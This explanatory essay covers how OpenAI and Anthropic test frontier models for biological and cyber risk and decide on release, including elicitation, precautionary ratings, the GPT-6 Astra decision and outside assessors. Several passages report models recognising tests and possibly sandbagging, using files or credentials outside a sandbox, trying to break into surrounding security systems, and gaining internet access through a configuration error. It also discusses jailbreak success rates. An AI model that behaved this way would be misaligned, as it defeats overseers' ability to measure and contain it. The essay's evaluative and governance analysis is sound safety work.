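All three methods can underestimate a model's ability if testers don't use the model well. *Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability, and it usually begins with a version that doesn't refuse requests. Otherwise a low score may reflect the model's safeguards instead of its knowledge. OpenAI's released gpt-oss model scored zero on one set of biological questions because it refused to answer them.

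Tools can also raise a model's score a lot. Planned Obsolescence describes how a Google team gave GPT-4 Turbo specialised debugging tools several months after its release. Its score on a cyberattack benchmark rose from about 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. But the US AI Safety Institute saw no clear improvement when it gave models DNA software for the Cloning Scenarios test.

A developer therefore has to estimate what people will be able to do with a model months later. After Claude 3 crossed none of Anthropic's warning levels, the company estimated a 30% chance that better techniques would change that within three months. Such estimates are uncertain, but a developer that ignores later improvements is assuming there won't be any.

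In trials, participants also have to do some of the elicitation. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, but 40% of the group with model access never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Whether this makes the trial unrealistic depends on the threat model. Many novices would use a model just as badly, but a determined attacker would have more reason to learn how to use it well.

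### The gpt-oss study

Elicitation matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can retrain the model afterwards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues estimated how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars could make OpenAI's gpt-oss. They trained the model further to stop it refusing requests and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it.

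OpenAI researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with a non-refusing version of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High in both biology and cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss did worse than o3. The retrained model fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

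Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and OpenAI published the weights.

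The researchers compared a version of gpt-oss retrained to be as dangerous as possible with other open models that they had not retrained. They acknowledge that this underestimates what the other models could do. Retraining those models too would probably have made gpt-oss's marginal risk look even smaller, so the flaw made the assessment more cautious.

The comparison with o3 is less secure because it shows that gpt-oss was below High only if OpenAI had rated o3 correctly. If o3's tests were too hard or drew out too little of its ability, the mistake would carry over to gpt-oss's rating. By then, OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the threshold was not far away.

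Even so, this was a much better test than checking whether the released model refused dangerous requests. Its main limit is that it estimated the worst case using 2025 methods, and people who have the weights can keep trying new ones.

### When a model recognises a test

Better elicitation may not be enough if a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Such a model might refuse more often, making its safeguards look stronger than they are. It might also sandbag, or deliberately hide its ability. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a set of questions, but gave wrong answers to a quarter of those because it suspected a test. It would score 45%. If the developer's warning level were 50%, the model would wrongly appear to be below it.

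Output from Anthropic's models increasingly mentions that the model might be in an evaluation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that this happened more often with Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, than with any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how the two models would behave in real use.

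Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep a model isolated. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is one of the release's most encouraging results, and the model may have become better behaved. But if Mythos 5.2 recognised more of the scenarios as tests than the earlier models did, some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

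A model that says it suspects a test may not be acting on that suspicion, and a model could also recognise a test without saying so. Testers can check whether the model behaves differently by giving it the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. Anthropic also monitors models during training, reads records of their use inside the company, and studies their internal workings. Outside organisations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 before its release.

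Benchmarks are probably the easiest tests for a model to recognise, since few real users ask hundreds of multiple-choice questions about virology. A long trial in which people ask for help with a failed experiment looks much more like ordinary use, which is another reason to run such trials. However, a model might still recognise the trial as a test if someone asked it to help plan an attack.

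## From test results to a release decision

At OpenAI, staff compare a model's test scores with levels they chose in advance, a committee judges what the scores mean, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model.

### Rating the model

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI puts every covered model through automated tests, which it calls *scalable evaluations*. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score that would suggest the model may have reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI sets this score before testing, which makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

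OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision and high recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged models that have really reached the threshold. *Recall* is the share of models over the threshold that the test flags. Suppose 5 out of 20 models have really reached the High threshold, and a test flags 6 models, including 4 of those 5. Its precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, and its recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Missing the fifth model is the most dangerous mistake, because OpenAI might release that model without the safeguards it needs. In practice nobody can calculate either figure for a biology test, because they would have to know which models could help a novice make a weapon.

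Staff put the results into a *Capabilities Report*, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for *deep dives*, which are slower studies such as expert red-teaming, laboratory trials and tests by outside organisations.

If every score is below its indicative threshold, the SAG can end its review. If a score is above the threshold, the group still doesn't have to rate the model High, because OpenAI bases the rating on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This discretion is sensible when a test is easier than the real task, as many biology benchmarks are, but it also gives a company that wants to release a model room to argue that a worrying score means little.

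OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models. Suppose the indicative threshold is 60% and a model scores 57%. If better tools add 5 points in the few months after its release, the model will then be over the threshold. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but doesn't specify a safety margin.

### Judging the safeguards

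When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a *Safeguards Report*. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, and report how well those safeguards work. They also assess the remaining risk and note any weaknesses in the evidence.

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that malicious users won't cause severe harm. Users may be unable to get dangerous help from the model, monitoring may catch them in time, or the company may give access only to people it trusts. To test the first argument, red-teamers might measure how much effort it takes to find a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. To test monitoring, staff might check how many accounts a red-teamer can open before anyone notices.

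Several imperfect safeguards can work well together, but only if they fail in different cases. Suppose refusals stop 90% of 1,000 dangerous requests and monitoring catches 80% of the remaining 100. Then 20 get through. If the people who can beat the refusals are also good at hiding what they're doing, monitoring might catch only 40% of those 100, and 60 would get through.

OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need little new testing. This saves time, but a new model can be easier to jailbreak than the last one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 report on those two models, where the company disclosed "regressions in jailbreak resistance". In response, OpenAI changed what the models would refuse.

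OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) compares the capability rating with the safeguards and with the risk from other companies' models. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". None of these options is a plain recommendation against release, though the group could presumably keep asking for changes until OpenAI abandoned the release.

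### Who can overrule whom

| Who | Role in a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Its chair has the final word within the group | OpenAI's leadership |
| OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or a delegate | Makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk | The board |
| The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions, demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different course | The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can remove directors |

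OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no veto. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make a decision without consulting it. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. A company needs someone to make the final decision, but a group whose members are appointed by leadership is poorly placed to resist a chief executive who is determined to release a model.

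OpenAI's board has much more power on paper than in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), which represents critics of OpenAI's restructuring, describes agreements under which the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety questions. Through the Safety and Security Committee, the nonprofit can also require measures to reduce a risk. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release in advance. If directors objected afterwards, OpenAI could withdraw a model, but not weights it had already published.

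Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold very sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations of the framework.

Governments can influence a release without a formal role in this procedure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the US government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before launching them in June. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave the models only to a small group of partners.

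### When a developer can't rule out a threshold

When the evidence doesn't show whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer can give it a *precautionary rating*, which means applying the safeguards as if the model had reached it.

In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for High capability in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had described the extra safeguards and testing a month earlier, as its models approached the High level.

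In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. That rating was also a precaution. Later ratings are worded less clearly. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. That word doesn't show whether OpenAI had measured these abilities or assumed them.

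Suppose safeguards would cost a company $5 million in lost business and, if the model really was High, releasing it without them would cause an expected $100 million of harm. If the safeguards prevented all of that harm, they would be worth adding once the chance that the model was High exceeded 5%. If they prevented only half of it, the chance would have to exceed 10%. In either case, the company should add them well before it thinks the model has probably crossed the threshold.

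Precaution also has drawbacks. Biologists and security researchers get more refusals, perhaps to guard against an ability the model doesn't have. Once a company has applied the safeguards, it has less reason to pay for a slow laboratory trial that would show whether they were necessary, so the public may never learn when a model became capable of helping a novice.

A precautionary High rating mainly requires better safeguards. A precautionary Critical rating is much more disruptive, because OpenAI's framework may then require the company to stop development. OpenAI had to choose between these two ratings for Astra.

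### How OpenAI rated Astra

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run remained on hold while smaller-scale training continued |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
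| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. It said that tests over the previous few days and expert assessments had shown large advances, but it gave no scores. The quick disclosure was useful to other companies and governments, though nobody outside OpenAI could check the reasoning.

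The company's *Path to Astra* also reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The flaws were public, so Astra may have scored perfectly because its training data included information about them.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and produced far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could hardly have memorised.

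This was a good way to check for contamination, but all 20 flaws came from a single piece of software. In expert-led tests, Astra built working attacks on a browser and an operating system, which broadened the evidence.

OpenAI applied its definition of Critical slightly loosely. The first condition requires a model to work "without human intervention", but OpenAI described Astra as working without a person guiding each step, which could still allow occasional help. The company also didn't explain how much the experts guided Astra during their tests. OpenAI could have kept Astra at High under a stricter reading, so its interpretation favoured caution.

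### The safeguards for Astra

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its failure rate was 8.5%, about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. With a 41% chance per attempt, at least one would almost always succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. The test also measures only the model's own refusals, while OpenAI uses separate classifiers to detect dangerous requests and monitors higher-risk accounts across several conversations.

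It is therefore hard to estimate residual risk from the percentage. OpenAI would also need to know how many jailbreaks get past the classifiers, and whether the people using them could complete an attack before staff stopped them. *Path to Astra* doesn't include this information, but OpenAI promised more detail on its testing in a system card at launch.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without being told to. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and made tempting shortcuts available. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. Mowshowitz describes it as already very good at recognising tests, even when its output doesn't mention them.

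Limiting access was the other main safeguard. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, then include more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company admitted these limits would also stop some businesses and agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI warned ordinary users that its monitoring might interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

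Restricting access makes sense when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws first. It works only if OpenAI chooses trustworthy users and nobody steals their accounts. If very few users get access, most defenders are left without the tool.

### Whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development

Under version 2, OpenAI has to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. The company didn't stop all development of Astra in August. It paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI wrote at the time that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

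The rule can reasonably be read in two ways. On one reading, OpenAI had no obligation to halt because it never had an unprotected Critical model. It didn't formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, and by then it said the safeguards were ready.

The other reading applies the precautionary approach consistently. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that ChatGPT agent had crossed the High threshold in biology, it acted as if the model had. If it had treated Astra the same way on 7 August, it would have stopped development until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it listed stronger controls that day, including isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. The framework doesn't define how detailed a specification has to be, so this reply is hard to refute.

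The second reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, because a developer needs protection most while it is still unsure how dangerous a model is. But OpenAI did slow down before it had proof, at considerable sacrifice, and its partial pause covered some of the riskiest work.

Outsiders can't settle the question from what OpenAI published. Version 2 contains two pages of security requirements for High models. In the August and September posts, OpenAI described specific safeguards for Astra but didn't set out a comparable standard for Critical. It also left out the SAG's recommendation, so readers can't tell whether the group supported the release or whether leadership followed its advice. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for a major release and information about the safeguards, with redactions where necessary, but it doesn't promise to publish the recommendation.

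OpenAI later proposed a stricter rule for the whole industry in an essay of 30 November, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Developers would have to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before they pass each capability threshold, so a written specification wouldn't be enough.

### OpenAI's practice by November 2026

OpenAI published a post about managing risk on 18 November. According to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, staff have to provide stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training. OpenAI acknowledged that this slows releases.

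OpenAI had also rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models in training have no live connection to the internet. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Once employees use a model for their own work, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and code, so the company relies more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

OpenAI's broadest halt followed an incident rather than a new rating. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Developers can't anticipate every such failure from a capability rating, because the danger also depends on how well engineers have set up the surrounding systems.

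Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also its first public release to reach High in AI self-improvement. On 23 November, OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT.

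In less than three months, the Critical rating had gone from being exceptional to applying to widely used products. The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough, so the decision now depends very heavily on the safeguards. If they fail, users would have access to a greater ability than any model OpenAI released before September had.

Exame, citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced either policy.

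### How Anthropic made its decisions

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in biology and chemistry. It nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

The two statements can both be true because CB-2 covers only weapons that could be far more damaging than past catastrophes. A model that helped a skilled team make a known weapon faster could therefore fall below that threshold. The distinction is very hard to test, but it is legitimate because a new kind of pathogen could do far more harm than a known one.

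The case therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement. Under a precautionary approach like the one OpenAI took with ChatGPT agent, Anthropic would have to decide whether it could rule out CB-2, which is harder than deciding whether the evidence shows that the model has reached it. Anthropic could fairly answer that a company that applied precaution at every threshold would soon give all its models the highest rating, so the ratings would no longer distinguish between them.

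Anthropic placed Opus 5.5, which it released in September, at CB-1, its nearest equivalent to OpenAI's High level. Both companies now release models at these levels to the public with safeguards, so the rating now determines which protections a model is released with, rather than whether it is released.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more on stopping development. OpenAI still has a written rule requiring a halt at the Critical risk level. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The gap is smaller in practice. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a stage of training to strengthen safety, according to Exame, and it temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. It also pointed out that keeping a model inside the company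 doesn't remove the risk.

### The problem of developers grading themselves

At both companies, the people who rate a model work for the organisation that wants to sell it. They choose the tests, decide how to interpret the scores, and judge whether their colleagues' safeguards are good enough. This can distort a decision even if everyone acts honestly. For example, if two experts disagree about an ambiguous result, a company with a launch date may find the reassuring expert more convincing.

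OpenAI also bears much of the cost of its safety measures itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company told The Register it wouldn't pass the cost of its new monitoring directly to customers.

OpenAI's recent record is some evidence against the most cynical view. The company rated Astra Critical on evidence it could have interpreted more leniently, delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and reported that jailbreak resistance fell in GPT-6.2. But the public sees only what a company discloses, and might never learn that a rating was too low.

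ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as well as a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court has yet to decide these allegations.

### Outside evaluators

The oldest response is to let outsiders test the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that independent assessments help confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. An outside biologist may also be more willing than an employee to say that a model is dangerous.

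Version 2 of OpenAI's framework commits the company to seek outside tests of a model's abilities only if it decides that a release warrants them, and if they are available and feasible. The SAG can also ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence but doesn't have to. The framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to accept what the testers or experts conclude.

A reviewer can also examine a developer's reasoning without repeating all its tests, as MCNAIR did for Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.1. This can expose a weak argument, but the reviewer still depends on the developer's evidence.

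### Embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives one assessor's account, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the others.

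| Organisation | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
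| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |

These investigations are useful, but no assessor has the task of checking OpenAI's misuse ratings, such as whether a model has reached High in biology or Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI said the first phase would focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An assessor might still discover that a model hides its abilities, which would cast doubt on every rating.

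The publication rules offer some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

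The main dispute is over access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

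Von Arx's objection matters because employees often know which results worried their colleagues and which tests the company dropped. An assessor who sees only the files they requested may not know what else to request. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company can also argue that it has to protect trade secrets and dangerous information.

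Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and praised its choice of assessors, but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. The pilot still gives outsiders access to unreleased models and training records, which they couldn't get by testing a finished product.

### What the law requires

Companies that voluntarily give outside evaluators access can later withdraw it. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly use companies' safety frameworks to hold them to account. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in the assessment, but they don't have to hire an auditor. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required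 annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The European Union's code of practice goes further on testing. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where a company can't find a suitable evaluator. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026, also includes independent assessment of safety controls. OpenAI cited the accord as one reason for the embedded assessments.

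Even a strict audit of OpenAI's legal commitments would have missed much of the Astra decision. The company's Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models and to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. In August, when OpenAI had to decide how much of Astra's training to pause, it had not yet released the model, and the decision rested mainly on the voluntary framework.

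A legal duty to hire an auditor would make it harder for a developer to skip steps. The auditor could confirm that staff ran the tests, that the SAG received both reports, and that leadership recorded its reasons. The auditor would find it much harder to show that the SAG had reached the wrong conclusion, because OpenAI's framework lets the group weigh all the evidence and sets no numerical limit on residual risk. To challenge the rating, an auditor would need to retest the model without its refusals, using experts and methods that the developer didn't choose.
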